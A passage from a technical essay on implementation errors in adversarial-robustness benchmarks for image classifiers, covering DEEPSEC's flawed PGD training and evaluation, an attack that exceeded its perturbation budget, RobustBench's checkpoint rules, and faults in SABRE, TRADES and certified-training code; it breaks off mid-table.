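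### A defence weakened in three ways

The defence that Carlini examined was PGD adversarial training. In *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (2019), Carlini listed three departures from the method of Mądry and colleagues:

- **Loss.** The original trains only on adversarial examples. DEEPSEC's version mixed clean images into the loss.
- **Network.** The original paper stresses that a network needs much more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify clean images. DEEPSEC's network was substantially smaller than recommended.
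- **Training time.** The original MNIST model trained for 83 epochs, and DEEPSEC's trained for 20.

In DEEPSEC's results, a weaker form of adversarial training did better than PGD adversarial training, the opposite of what earlier work had found. Carlini suggests only tentatively that the three faults caused the reversal, and the results don't show how much each one contributed. But all three would be expected to hold back PGD training, which is harder for a network to learn from than training on weaker attacks. A small network that trains briefly may learn to resist one-step perturbations but fail to learn from stronger ones.

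The owner of the DEEPSEC repository replied on the same page, admitting that the team had "carelessly mixed" clean and adversarial examples and promising a correction. However, the owner argued that the mixing should not weaken the model, because a clean image is itself within the permitted budget and adds only useless extra data.

PGD training looks for the worst permitted perturbation. A clean image counts as a permitted perturbation, with δ equal to zero, but it is normally one of the easiest, so each clean example in the loss moves part of the training effort from hard cases to easy ones. Aleksander Mądry, who joined the discussion, said that his group had found models trained on a mix of clean and adversarial images to be less robust overall.

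The owner defended the team's choice of network and number of epochs. All the retrained defences used the same architecture, batch size, optimiser and number of epochs as the undefended model, because the team thought it unfair to compare defences on different networks or to tune each to its best. The owner accepted that a further set of experiments, with a larger network for every retrained defence, would be better.

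Carlini replied that the original paper claimed large capacity as one of its three contributions, so a small network could not represent the method. Mądry wrote that a comparison with a fixed architecture and number of steps could be valid, but that the experimenter would then have to retune the remaining settings, such as those of the PGD attack. Values chosen for a large network and long training may not suit a small network trained briefly.

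Mądry's position is the most defensible. Comparing small networks trained for 20 epochs is a reasonable way to find out which defence works best when computing power is scarce. It doesn't show which defence is more robust in general, but Ling and colleagues drew that general conclusion. Training for 83 epochs isn't necessarily right either, since Rice and colleagues later found that longer adversarial training can do harm on CIFAR-10. But for DEEPSEC, Ling and colleagues changed a recipe known to work without checking that the new one worked too. The mixed loss is a separate problem, because no notion of fairness required it.

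Ling and colleagues later wrote in their repository's README that they had restructured all the code. The repository was last changed on 21 May 2019 and still had 15 open issues when last checked in August 2024, according to the *DEEPSEC* entry on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects.

### Faults that the original code would not have cured

DEEPSEC would have had serious problems even if it had used the original code for every attack and defence. The largest was that the team generated adversarial examples on undefended models and then tested them on defended ones. This measures whether attacks transfer between models, but it misses examples that fool only the defended model, which an attacker with access to that model would look for.

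In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), Carlini compares testing a new defence with existing attacks to testing a new computer chip with old malware. If the chip stored the bytes of each number in an unusual order, every existing malicious program would stop working. The chip would be no more secure, because an attacker could rewrite the programs for the new order.

The repository's owner answered that the paper's second section began by limiting its scope to an attacker who knows the model fully but is unaware of any defence. The owner added that attacks adapted to each defence depend heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given adaptation is the best. This is true of any evaluation that uses attacks. But a benchmark can run an unadapted attack directly on each defended model without any special skill. The owner said that DEEPSEC's code could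 do this for most defences if the user swapped in the defended model's file.

Carlini then asked for the restriction to appear in the abstract and beside every general conclusion. Before DEEPSEC was presented, a speaker at another security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that existing defences work against white-box attacks. Ling and colleagues had called all the defences "more or less effective", but Carlini says most had 0% robust accuracy against the best attacks then known.

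Another design fault was that Ling and colleagues summarised each defence by its average accuracy over many attacks. An attacker would choose whichever attack works best, so they should have reported the lowest accuracy or, better still, the share of images that the defence classifies correctly under every attack. NAT, a simpler form of adversarial training, had the highest average on CIFAR-10, although attacks run directly on the two defences had found it less robust than the method of Mądry and colleagues. Because averaging also favoured NAT, correcting the PGD training code might not have been enough to rank the two correctly.

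The average also combined different threat models. Carlini calculates that a score of 60% describes an attacker who picks a type of limit at random, choosing ℓ∞ 50% of the time, ℓ2 45% and ℓ0 (a cap on the number of altered pixels) 5%, then picks a random attack of that type and fails 60% of the time. No real attacker behaves like that. The average also penalised defences for failing at tasks they were never meant for. For example, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model is designed to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 (about 0.031), but DEEPSEC tested it with other kinds of attack as well.

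Some comparisons between attacks used a different set of images for each attack. Ling and colleagues tested the defended model only on examples that had fooled the undefended one. LLC, a single-step attack that aims for the class the model considers least likely, had 134 such examples, while ILLC, its stronger multi-step version, had 1,000. Against the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model, LLC succeeded on 39% of its examples (about 52 images) and ILLC on 16.3% (163 images), so LLC appears better by percentage even though ILLC fooled the defended model on more images.

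The budgets were also too large in places. Some CIFAR-10 tests allowed changes of 0.1 or 0.2, three to six times the usual limit, and other tests went up to 0.6. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey, so no classifier can be right about all of them. One table showed attacks on MNIST succeeding less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. A larger budget still allows every perturbation that the smaller one did, so a drop in success means the attack is not searching properly.

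### Which way each error moves the score

Errors in a rewrite do not simply add noise. They push scores in directions that a reader can often predict. For a given trained model, let R(ε) be its true robust accuracy at budget ε, and let m be the share of test images that are vulnerable but that the attack fails to break. An attack that respects the budget then gives the measured score

$$A = R(\varepsilon) + m$$

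A weaker attack misses more of the images that a stronger one could break, so it inflates the reported robust accuracy of every defence, but by different amounts. Suppose one defence has a true robust accuracy of 50% and another 45%. If the attack misses 2% of the images on the first and 10% on the second, the benchmark reports 52% and 55%, and ranks the less robust defence higher. Defences that make gradients hard to follow usually gain the most, because poor attacks depend on easy gradients.

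A bug in a defence's training code changes R itself. The attack may then measure the new model quite accurately, but that model is not the one described in the defence's paper. Such bugs usually lower the score because the published recipe was chosen for its robustness, and a random change seldom improves it. However, if a rewrite accidentally includes a step that blocks gradients, the model may look more robust because the attack can no longer use them to find adversarial examples.

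An attack that exceeds its budget does something different again. If it allows changes of up to ε′, which is larger than ε, the score becomes

$$A' = R(\varepsilon') + m'$$

where m′ is the share of images that are vulnerable at ε′ but that the attack misses. R(ε′) can be far below R(ε), so A′ may fall below the true robust accuracy at the stated budget. The score is then no longer an upper bound on anything the benchmark claims to measure.

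| Mistake | Effect on measured robust accuracy | Defences affected |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty training code | Usually too low | Only the one with the fault |
| Attack too weak | Too high | All, by different amounts |
| Examples replayed from an undefended model | Too high | All, by different amounts |
| Attack exceeds its budget | Often too low | All that the attack is run on |

Mistakes in a benchmark can partly cancel out, so a score may look plausible and still be wrong. In DEEPSEC, the faulty training should have lowered the score for PGD adversarial training, while the weak, replayed attacks raised it.

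The direction of an error also matters because researchers are less likely to look for errors that help their case. Somebody who proposes a new defence often rewrites older ones for comparison, and the new defence looks better if an older one has a bug or if the attack on the new one is weak. Somebody who proposes an attack benefits if an error lets the attack exceed its budget.

### The same attack in different libraries

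DEEPSEC used newly written attack code, but results also differ between popular attack libraries. *AttackBench* (2024) compares more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks in over 800 configurations. It tests them in a common set-up because papers proposing attacks tend to use different models, settings and amounts of computation, which can make each new attack look better than the last.

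Its companion paper, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), reports tests of 102 attacks on nine networks, using images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The benchmark scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result from any tested attack. Only APGD (the self-adjusting form of PGD that AutoAttack uses), σ-zero, DDN and PDPGD came consistently close on both datasets.

Different implementations of the same attack gave different results. *Evaluating the Evaluators* warns that seemingly minor differences in code can dramatically change how robust a model appears, and recommends auditing an implementation before using it. *AttackBench* also reports faults that kept many attacks from finding better solutions and stopped some from running.

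In the DEEPSEC comparisons, two versions of FGSM differed by about 35 points on one MNIST network, and two versions of JSMA differed by 19. These gaps are probably extreme, because at least one version of each attack was faulty, and they come from a single small network.

Versions can also differ without any bug, because programmers choose different default settings. Carlini's early draft gives an example from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model. The attack balances the size of the change against the aim of misclassification, and it finds this balance by repeatedly halving a range of values. DEEPSEC's code halved the range five times instead of the original code's ten, and the DEEPSEC paper did not mention the difference. Carlini adds that this setting often has little effect.

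DEEPSEC's paper and the instructions supplied with its code also gave different settings for an attack that adds a random step before FGSM. The paper gave a budget of 0.05 and a step of 0.05, while the instructions suggested 0.1 and 0.5. A researcher following the paper would therefore have run a different attack from one following the instructions, under the same name. The paper also left out the number of iterations for its gradient-based attacks. To make a result traceable, a benchmark has to report the library, its version and every setting, including the defaults.

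### An attack that exceeded its limit

A dispute that began in late 2024 illustrates the opposite error. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that gives a network several versions of each image at different resolutions. It then combines predictions from the network's intermediate layers and its output, using a rule called CrossMax. Against AutoAttack in its strongest mode for randomised models, the defence reached about 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, level with the top three models on RobustBench, even though it used no adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, it beat the best existing model by 5 points.

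Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) argued in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence appeared robust only because it hid useful gradients from the attack. They designed an attack specifically for this defence and reported that robust accuracy fell to 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

Fort tried to reproduce the result with separate code that tracked the size of every perturbation, and could not. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traces the discrepancy to the way the attack ran PGD in several rounds. Each round started from the image that the previous round had produced, and the code measured the budget from that starting point instead of from the original image. If x is the original image and δ_r is the change made in round r, the image after n rounds is

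$$x^{(n)} = x + \sum_{r=1}^{n}\delta_r, \qquad \|\delta_r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

so the total change could be as large as nε. The attack used 20 rounds by default, which with a budget of 8/255 allowed changes of up to 160/255. When Fort ran the code, the largest change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. One finished example had a change of 83/255, which is plainly visible.

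The PGD function was correct and clipped the perturbation properly within each round. The bug was in the few lines that called it repeatedly, so someone who read only the PGD code, or tested it for a single round, would have missed it.

The upper limit of 160/255 is about 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly above the limit of 0.6 that Carlini criticised in DEEPSEC. An attacker can turn any image grey within that limit, so an attack that used all of it could reduce any classifier to guessing. The original near-zero result was therefore very weak evidence that this defence had failed.

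The attackers quickly accepted the correction. Jie Zhang, the first author, confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr publicly called it an "unfortunate mistake" two days later. Their revised paper enforces the budget and reports robust accuracy of 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

Fort gives a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 and calls the defence's robustness "non-trivial". This does not contradict the 14%, because the two tests used different models. Zhang and colleagues attacked a simple version from a public demonstration notebook, while Fort used a stronger one built on all 54 layers of a ResNet152. Both figures are upper bounds, so a better attack could lower either.

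The bug therefore lowered the defence's score by 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100 but did not change the main conclusion. On CIFAR-10, the corrected score of 11% is still far below the 70% first reported, so Zhang and colleagues were right that AutoAttack had greatly overestimated the defence's robustness. The bug had still exaggerated the drop, as Fort said. The same bug in a benchmark would have done much more damage, because it would have pushed the scores of good and bad defences towards zero and hidden the differences between them.

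Fort also argues that some successful attacks within the 8/255 budget should not count against a model, because they also change what people see. At a lecture in Lausanne, the audience mostly gave the same labels as the model, calling an altered photograph of a house a road and an altered photograph of the sea a mountain. The evidence is thin, because there were only two images and the audience had to choose from a short list of classes. But if the effect turned out to be common, it would be a problem with the threat model that correct code would not remove.

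Zhang and colleagues now advise researchers to save their adversarial examples and check them with a separate script. The script only has to load each original image and its altered copy, find the largest difference between them and compare it with the budget. It shares no code with the attack, so a bug in the attack can't carry over into the check, and it works with attacks from any library. It can't detect an attack that is too weak, because small perturbations also stay within the budget. Detecting that problem requires running a second attack on the same weights, preferably with someone else's code.

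## How do benchmarks use the authors' code, and what does it fix?

Dong and colleagues set out to avoid DEEPSEC's mistakes. Their benchmark, published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2020, includes only defences whose original source code and trained models are public. They explain in an appendix that they use the authors' code and weights "to prevent implementation errors", and they list this as one of three differences from DEEPSEC. The other two are a wider range of threat models and a different way of reporting results.

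### A benchmark built from released models

The benchmark has 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, and each set includes one undefended network for comparison. The CIFAR-10 set includes PGD adversarial training, TRADES, JPEG compression, a certified defence and ADP, which trains three networks to make diverse predictions and then combines them. Other researchers had already broken several of the weaker defences, but Dong and colleagues included them to see how they behave under different threat models.

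The benchmark lists 15 attacks but uses only 12 methods, because it counts three of the methods twice. Five of the attacks are white-box, four are transfer attacks, four query the model for its output probabilities up to 20,000 times, and two use only the predicted class. Unlike DEEPSEC's, the white-box attacks run directly on each defended model. If a defence hides its gradients or makes them random, Dong and colleagues give these attacks an approximate or averaged gradient instead.

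They report each result as a curve, because a single score depends on the budget the experimenter happened to choose. For each image, a search finds the smallest budget r_i at which the attack succeeds, with r_i = 0 if the model misclassifies the unaltered image. Accuracy at any budget ε is then the share of images that need a larger one:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\,[\,r_i>\varepsilon\,]$$

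A curve built this way can only fall as the budget grows, which rules out anomalies like DEEPSEC's, where attacks did worse with a larger budget. A second curve plots accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries, which distinguishes a defence that fails after 10 steps from one that fails after 100.

The most robust models in the benchmark used PGD-based adversarial training, and they were also robust under threat models they had not trained for. But the ranking of two defences could depend on the perturbation budget. On a scale from 0 to 1, TRADES was more accurate than plain PGD training at a budget of 0.05 and less accurate at 0.15. Both budgets are larger than the usual 8/255 (about 0.03).

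### Four ways to include a defence

Few benchmarks can be as strict as this one. Croce and Hein, for example, tested AutoAttack on the original models where they could download them or get them from the authors, and retrained the rest with the authors' released code. A benchmark can also port released code to another framework or rewrite the defence from the paper. Each of these methods leaves different errors in place.

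| How the defence enters | Errors this removes | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Test the authors' checkpoint | All errors in training, including chance differences between runs | Wrong preprocessing, wrong variant of the network, missing test-time settings |
| Retrain with the authors' code | Misread or missing training settings, if the code contains those the authors used | The above, plus chance, changed library versions and wrong command-line options |
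| Port the authors' code | Guesswork about what the method does | The above, plus differences between frameworks and translation mistakes |
| Rewrite from the paper | Dependence on the authors' code and any bugs in it | All of the above, plus every setting the paper leaves out |

None of the four does anything about a weak attack.

A port can move either a model's trained weights or its training code to another framework. Moving the weights is easier, since the port only has to compute the same outputs as the original. To port the training code, the optimiser, data augmentation and batch normalisation must all behave as they did before, and a small difference in any of them can build up over many epochs.

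*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) had to reimplement BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of transformations to each image before classifying it. BaRT's authors had released only snippets of their source code, in an appendix. The team wrote to them and followed their advice as closely as possible, but still had to change the defence. One snippet, which removes noise from the image, did not run on the team's version of the image-processing library, so they modified it and used less random parameters. They also had to handle an error that BaRT's authors acknowledged occurred with newer versions of the library. The error came up 47 times in a pass over 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the team found that its effect on the defence's randomness was negligible.

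The less random parameters are a bigger concern, because BaRT relies on randomness. A reader who sees a low score for this version can't be sure how the original would have done. The team did at least describe their changes, so others can judge how far the result applies to BaRT itself.

If someone rewrites the code from the paper alone and gets the published result, the paper's description is probably complete and the result probably doesn't come from a quirk of one codebase. Testing a checkpoint can't show this. But benchmarks usually aim to measure how robust a particular defence is, and the authors' weights are the safest starting point for that.

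### RobustBench's entry rules

RobustBench also relies on the authors' models, but it is an open leaderboard, so it needs rules for new entries. Croce and colleagues require that the model meet the restrictions on randomness, zero gradients and test-time optimisation, that a public paper describe the method, and that the authors share the checkpoint with the maintainers.

The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves, which guards against mistakes in both the authors' own evaluation and someone else's rewrite of the defence. Authors who have not shared a checkpoint can get a temporary entry if they run AutoAttack on their model. The leaderboard marks these entries as unverified, and the maintainers may remove them if the authors don't provide a checkpoint.

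According to the project's instructions, Croce and colleagues accept private checkpoints by email and add those models only to the leaderboard. Models with public checkpoints can also go into the Model Zoo, a collection that anyone can download and attack with a couple of lines of code. An entry with a private checkpoint is therefore weaker evidence, because the maintainers have checked the score but outsiders can't repeat the test or try a better attack.

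Storing the shared models costs little. In 2021, the whole Model Zoo took up about 24 GB and fitted into a storage plan that cost $2 a month. But running AutoAttack on a fairly large CIFAR-10 model took 11.8 hours on one graphics processor.

### Why a checkpoint can still give the wrong score

Croce and colleagues call loading someone else's weights time-consuming and not straightforward, mainly because architectures vary slightly and models scale their inputs differently. Research code is also often untidy. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark in which language models try to break published defences automatically, uses the defences' real code and describes it as messy.

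Input normalisation is the more dangerous of the two problems, because a mistake can leave clean accuracy untouched. Many networks expect each colour channel to have its mean μ subtracted and the result divided by its standard deviation σ:

$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the benchmark normalises the images first and then lets the attack change z by up to ε. The attack can then change the actual pixel values by at most σε. The CIFAR-10 model of Rice and colleagues uses a σ of 0.2471 for the red channel, so a budget of 8/255 becomes about 2/255. The attacker has only a quarter of the permitted budget, so the defence looks far more robust than it is. Accuracy on unaltered images is unaffected, so checking it would not reveal the mistake.

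The remedy is to make normalisation part of the model. RobustBench's version of the Rice model takes pixel values between 0 and 1 and normalises them as its first step, so every attack works on the same scale. Kim (2020) tells users of *Torchattacks*, a PyTorch library of attacks, to do the same. If the benchmark then normalises the images again by mistake, clean accuracy will normally drop and somebody will notice.

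Two networks with the same name can differ in architecture. RobustBench's code for wide residual networks, such as WRN-34-10, has a switch called "sub_block1" that is on for one 2020 model and off for another. A checkpoint has to be loaded into the variant it came from. If the names and shapes of the layers don't match, the program normally stops with an error. A difference in how the layers are connected is harder to spot, because the weights may load without an error and the network may then produce slightly wrong outputs.

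On ImageNet, the way the benchmark resizes and crops each photograph matters too. RobustBench lets each model keep its own preprocessing and image resolution, and treats them as part of the model's design. In a separate test of accuracy on blurred, foggy and otherwise corrupted ImageNet pictures, which involves no attacker, the maintainers mistakenly enlarged and cropped images that were already the right size. When they fixed this in May 2022, the top two models swapped places, even though both had been entered correctly.

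### A check to run before the benchmark's attacks

Most of these mistakes show up if the benchmark first repeats the experiment in the defence's own paper. The check below works for a defence obtained in any of the four ways.

1. **Fix the version and environment.** Record the exact version of the code, a checksum of the checkpoint file and the version of every library. Put the authors' preprocessing and test-time settings in the same record.
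2. **Reproduce the clean accuracy.** Use the full test set, or the same images as the paper, and decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable.
3. **Reproduce the robust accuracy with the paper's own attack.** Match its budget, number of steps, step size and starting point. Again, set the tolerance in advance.
4. **For a port, compare it with the original.** Both versions should give the same predictions with the same confidence.
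5. **Run the benchmark's attacks.** Save the adversarial examples and measure the size of each change on the original pixel scale.

People often skip the third step and go straight to AutoAttack, but a stronger attack can't show whether the copy is faithful. For the Rice model, RobustBench lists a reported robust accuracy of 58% and an AutoAttack score of 53.42%. Without the third step, someone who measured 53% with AutoAttack couldn't tell whether the gap of about five points came from the stronger attack or from a fault in the copy.

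The tolerance should depend on how the defence was obtained. A checkpoint involves no new training, so its clean accuracy on the same images should match almost exactly. Croce and colleagues found that different versions of PyTorch and its image library changed clean accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.16 points, or eight images out of 5,000. They suspect small differences in resizing caused this, so they fixed the library versions. They saw no such effect on CIFAR-10, so even a 0.1-point difference there would deserve an explanation.

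Robust accuracy needs hardly any more tolerance if the images and the attack are the same, since the standard deviation of AutoAttack's score across random seeds was below 0.02 points in tests by Croce and colleagues. Changing the sample of images matters far more. Croce and Hein measured 27.6% on 1,000 ImageNet images for a ResNet-50 from the Robustness library, a public collection of code and models, while RobustBench lists 29.22% for that library's ResNet-50 on 5,000 images. Sampling error alone could explain this gap of 1.6 points, since the margin of error on 1,000 images is nearly three points. RobustBench publishes the list of its 5,000 images so that others can test on the same ones.

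A retrained model needs a wider tolerance because training involves chance. Let s be the standard deviation between training runs. If the paper reports one run and the benchmark averages k new ones, a tolerance of two standard deviations is

$$T = 2s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

When s is 0.2 points, as is typical of the CIFAR-10 results described earlier, T is about 0.6 points for one new run and 0.5 for three. For a method whose runs vary by 0.7 points, a single new run could differ from the published score by two points even if nothing is wrong. About one faithful copy in 20 will differ by more than T by chance, so a failed check is a reason to investigate before rejecting the defence.

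The kind of mismatch helps to identify the cause. If clean accuracy is wrong, the likely causes are the preprocessing, the architecture or the checkpoint file. If clean accuracy is right but robust accuracy is too high, the attack is probably weaker than the paper's, perhaps because of the normalisation error above. If robust accuracy is too low, the attack may be exceeding its perturbation budget, or a model may have been retrained with the wrong weight decay or stopping point.

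The comparison for ports is the one Carlini used on DEEPSEC's MNIST model. It covers confidence as well as prediction because most attacks follow small changes in the model's outputs.

A port's gradients can differ from the original's even when its outputs match perfectly. Some defences contain a step such as rounding, for which the original code may define a special gradient. A port could lose that gradient, and gradient-based attacks would then fail because it is missing. It is therefore worth comparing gradients on a few images as well. It is also worth following Carlini in testing adversarial examples made on the port against the original model. If they work only on the port, the port has an error.

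### Real defences and weak attacks

A defence can pass every one of these checks and still get a misleading score. Croce and colleagues make this criticism of the benchmark by Dong and colleagues. In a few cases, they write, the benchmark suggested higher robustness than the original papers had reported, and it left out some of the best attacks and defences of the time. They don't name the cases, but the figures for two well-known CIFAR-10 defences fit the description:

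| Defence | Originally reported | Dong and colleagues, 20-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 48.3% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 56.8% | 53.08% |

For TRADES, the 20-step attack had a slightly larger budget than the test that produced the other two figures (8/255 against 0.031), which should have lowered the score. The score was higher instead, so the 20-step attack was probably weaker. The comparison for PGD training is less certain. Dong and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 87.3% and Croce and Hein measured 87.14%, so the two teams may have used different checkpoints, which a checksum would have confirmed or ruled out.

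The benchmark's own results also suggest that its white-box attacks were weak. An attacker who can see the model's gradients should do at least as well as one who can only query it. But 𝒩Attack, a query-based method, reduced TRADES's accuracy to 55.8%, one point lower than any white-box attack in the benchmark did. It reduced ADP's accuracy to 2.4%, against 12.2% for the best white-box attack. RobustBench treats this pattern as a warning, and AutoAttack flags a model if its query-based attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished.

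Dong and colleagues applied their rule to the defences, which came from the original authors, but not to the attacks. They ran the attacks on a new platform they had built, because the existing libraries each offered fewer than 10 of the 15 attacks. They also used the same attack settings for every defence and left the effect of those settings to future work. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) had already argued for reference implementations of attacks, because without one a high score might mean either a more robust model or a weaker version of the attack.

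The ranking didn't change in this case, because both scores in the table were about four points above AutoAttack's and TRADES led by roughly nine points either way. A weak attack inflates the scores of other defences far more. Croce and Hein tested a model trained with a 2019 method called bilateral adversarial training. Under AutoAttack's improved version of PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, it scored 69.62%, compared with 61.74% for a model trained with extra unlabelled images. With the other loss that AutoAttack uses, the first model fell to 29.73% and the second only to 59.54%. A benchmark could have used the authors' code for both defences and still ranked them in the wrong order because of the loss used in the attack.

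AutoAttack avoids that error by using both losses, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still calls it a popular benchmark. But RobustBench lets anyone submit a stronger attack, and its leaderboard lists the lowest robust accuracy found so far beside AutoAttack's result. One flagged defence had a published score of 52.4%, which AutoAttack cut to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then restarted the query-based attack 30 times instead of running it once, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

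## When does the authors' own code mislead?

Running the authors' code prevents a benchmark's own implementation mistakes from affecting a defence's score, but the authors' mistakes and poor training settings can still affect it. Both problems are well documented. The SABRE defence looked robust only because of an error in its released code, and TRADES looked weaker than it really was because of the training settings in its released version.

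### SABRE

SABRE is a defence that alters each image before a classifier receives it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted SABRE in 2024, five years after it accepted the DEEPSEC paper. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) pointed out two of its published results that no correct evaluation could have produced.

One was an accuracy of more than 60% on MNIST with a budget of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who turns every image solid grey, as that budget allows, leaves any classifier right about only one of the ten digits, or about 10% of the images. The other was an accuracy of 83% on unaltered images and 94% under attack. An attacker is always free to leave an image alone, so true robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. If R(ε) is the true robust accuracy at budget ε, any classifier on MNIST must satisfy

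$$R(\varepsilon)\le R(0)\ \text{ for every } \varepsilon, \qquad R(0.5)\lesssim 0.1$$

SABRE replied that its defence removes noise from the input and so makes the classifier more accurate. Carlini answered that, if so, an attack that did nothing would have beaten the attacks in the paper, so those attacks must have been very weak.

According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), the technical account of the attack, the cause was one line of code that put SABRE's image transformation inside a wrapper. The wrapper replaces the transformation's true gradient with an approximation. Attackers use such wrappers when a defence contains a step with no useful gradient, but here the true gradient was useful. Once Carlini removed the wrapper, SABRE's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

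The authors said that their first release had been incomplete, and published a new version with a component that the paper had not described. This component rounded numbers. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so this time the attack did need a wrapper, which the code lacked. Carlini added one by changing one line and broke the defence again. The authors said that another fix was on its way, and released it after Carlini had waited more than six weeks and written publicly about the delay. The fix changed about 300 lines, and Carlini broke the new version by disabling one line.

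The authors said they left the new component out of the paper because space was short and it was not fundamental to the method. Carlini replied that if the component isn't necessary, the defence is insecure, and if it is necessary, the paper should have described it.

A benchmark that used SABRE's released code could easily have repeated the error. The faulty line was in the file that defines the defended model, so a researcher who imported the model and ran a different gradient-based attack on it would probably have received the same misleading gradient. The reproduction check described in the previous section would not have caught the fault, because running the authors' attack on the authors' model reproduces the published number. An attack that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack, would have been more likely to expose it, though comparing the published figures with the two inequalities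 above would have been quicker.

Carlini describes a case similar to SABRE from the previous year's conference. The defence's authors reported that attacks with a budget of 2.5 succeeded only about 30% of the time, although a budget of 1 is enough to replace any image with any other. *AutoAdvExBench* counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that turned out to be ineffective, though many of those failures had nothing to do with faulty code.

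The three releases also make "the authors' code" ambiguous. The first release matches the paper most closely, but SABRE's authors no longer defend it. Anyone running a benchmark therefore has to state exactly which version they used.

Old code often doesn't run. *AutoAdvExBench* selected 211 varied defence papers with public code, spent a few hours trying to run each one, and succeeded with 46. Most failures came from outdated libraries or missing instructions, and *AutoAdvExBench* stresses that this doesn't make the papers wrong. But a researcher who updates old code until it runs has started to port it, and can introduce new errors.

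### Faults that lower a score

Errors in released code can also make a method look worse than it is. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reports examples from certified training, which trains a network so that a verifier can prove many of its predictions robust. Researchers compare these methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the prediction is both correct and proven robust.

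Mao and colleagues rewrote six such methods in one codebase and found two faults in how earlier implementations handled batch normalisation. When a batch is too large for a graphics processor's memory, programmers often split it and add up the gradients. Some code calculated the normalisation statistics from each piece instead of the whole batch. Other code updated the statistics more than once between weight updates, so the clean and adversarial parts of the loss effectively came from slightly different networks. This prevented researchers from training on a mixture of the two losses. Mao and colleagues say people overlooked both faults because finding them requires reading the code closely.

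The choice of code may have a large effect on results. Mao and colleagues trained a small five-layer network with their own code and with an earlier research group's, both times using settings chosen for a larger network. With the earlier code, interval bound propagation (IBP), one of the oldest methods, reached a certified accuracy of 81.81%, while a newer method called MTL-IBP reached 91.45%. With Mao and colleagues' code, IBP reached 92.88% and MTL-IBP 92.49%. The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the code from that of the settings, but someone who ran only the earlier code would have concluded that MTL-IBP was far better.

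### TRADES with a different weight decay

Pang and colleagues object to benchmarks that run released code or checkpoints directly. In such benchmarks, they write, "some actually effective improvements would be under-estimated" because their authors chose poor hyperparameters. This can happen even when the code has no bugs.

Pang and colleagues used TRADES as their main example. Its released CIFAR-10 checkpoint scores 53.08% under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.031, slightly below the 53.34% of a 2020 method called self-adaptive training. They raised the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 and retrained the model five times on the same architecture, WRN-34-10, for an average score of 54.28%. With a budget of 8/255 and a deeper network, WRN-34-20, one retrained model reached 54.39%. This returned TRADES, a 2019 method, to first place on the AutoAttack leaderboard for models trained without extra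 data, where the previous best was 53.74%.

TRADES was clearly better than its released checkpoint suggested. It is less certain that TRADES was the best of these methods, because Pang and colleagues compared their retrained model with other groups' models as released. Two of the four earlier models that it outperformed at 8/255 had been trained with a weight decay of 0.0002, the value that had worsened TRADES's results. Those two might also have improved with retraining.

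### Two comparisons with different winners

People who defend released code and people who want to retrain everything are often answering different questions. Let S(m, h) be the robust accuracy of method m when it is trained with settings h, and let h_m be the settings that the method's authors chose. An as-published comparison ranks methods by

$$S(m,h_m)$$

A matched-settings comparison instead ranks them by one of two quantities:

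$$S(m,h_0)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_{h\in H_m(B)} S(m,h)$$

In the first, every method uses the same settings h₀. In the second, the experimenter tries a set of candidate settings H_m(B) for each method m, within a tuning budget B, and keeps the candidate that does best on validation images.

Suppose there are two defences, A and B, and three possible settings, h₁, h₂ and h₃. A was published with h₁ and B with h₃. The scores below are invented.

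| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defence A** | 51% (as published) | 54% | 50% |
| **Defence B** | 49% | 52% | 53% (as published) |

As published, B beats A by 53% to 51%. If both defences are tuned equally over all three settings, A beats B by 54% to 53%. B is therefore the better choice for someone who wants to download a robust model today, but someone deciding which training method to develop further would do better with A, because its lower published score came from a poor choice of settings.

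The table also shows that giving both methods the same settings isn't enough to determine which is better. A wins by two points if both use h₁ or h₂, but B wins by three if both use h₃.

Something similar happened in certified training. Mao and colleagues compared previously published scores with the scores that the same methods reached in their codebase after tuning. These are the results for four of them on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, at a budget of 1/255:

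| Method | What it trains on | Published certified accuracy | After tuning | After tuning, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Bounds on the network's outputs over all permitted perturbations | 17.87% | 19.82% | 19.87% |
| CROWN-IBP | The same, with tighter bounds | 17.93% | 22.14% | 21.69% |
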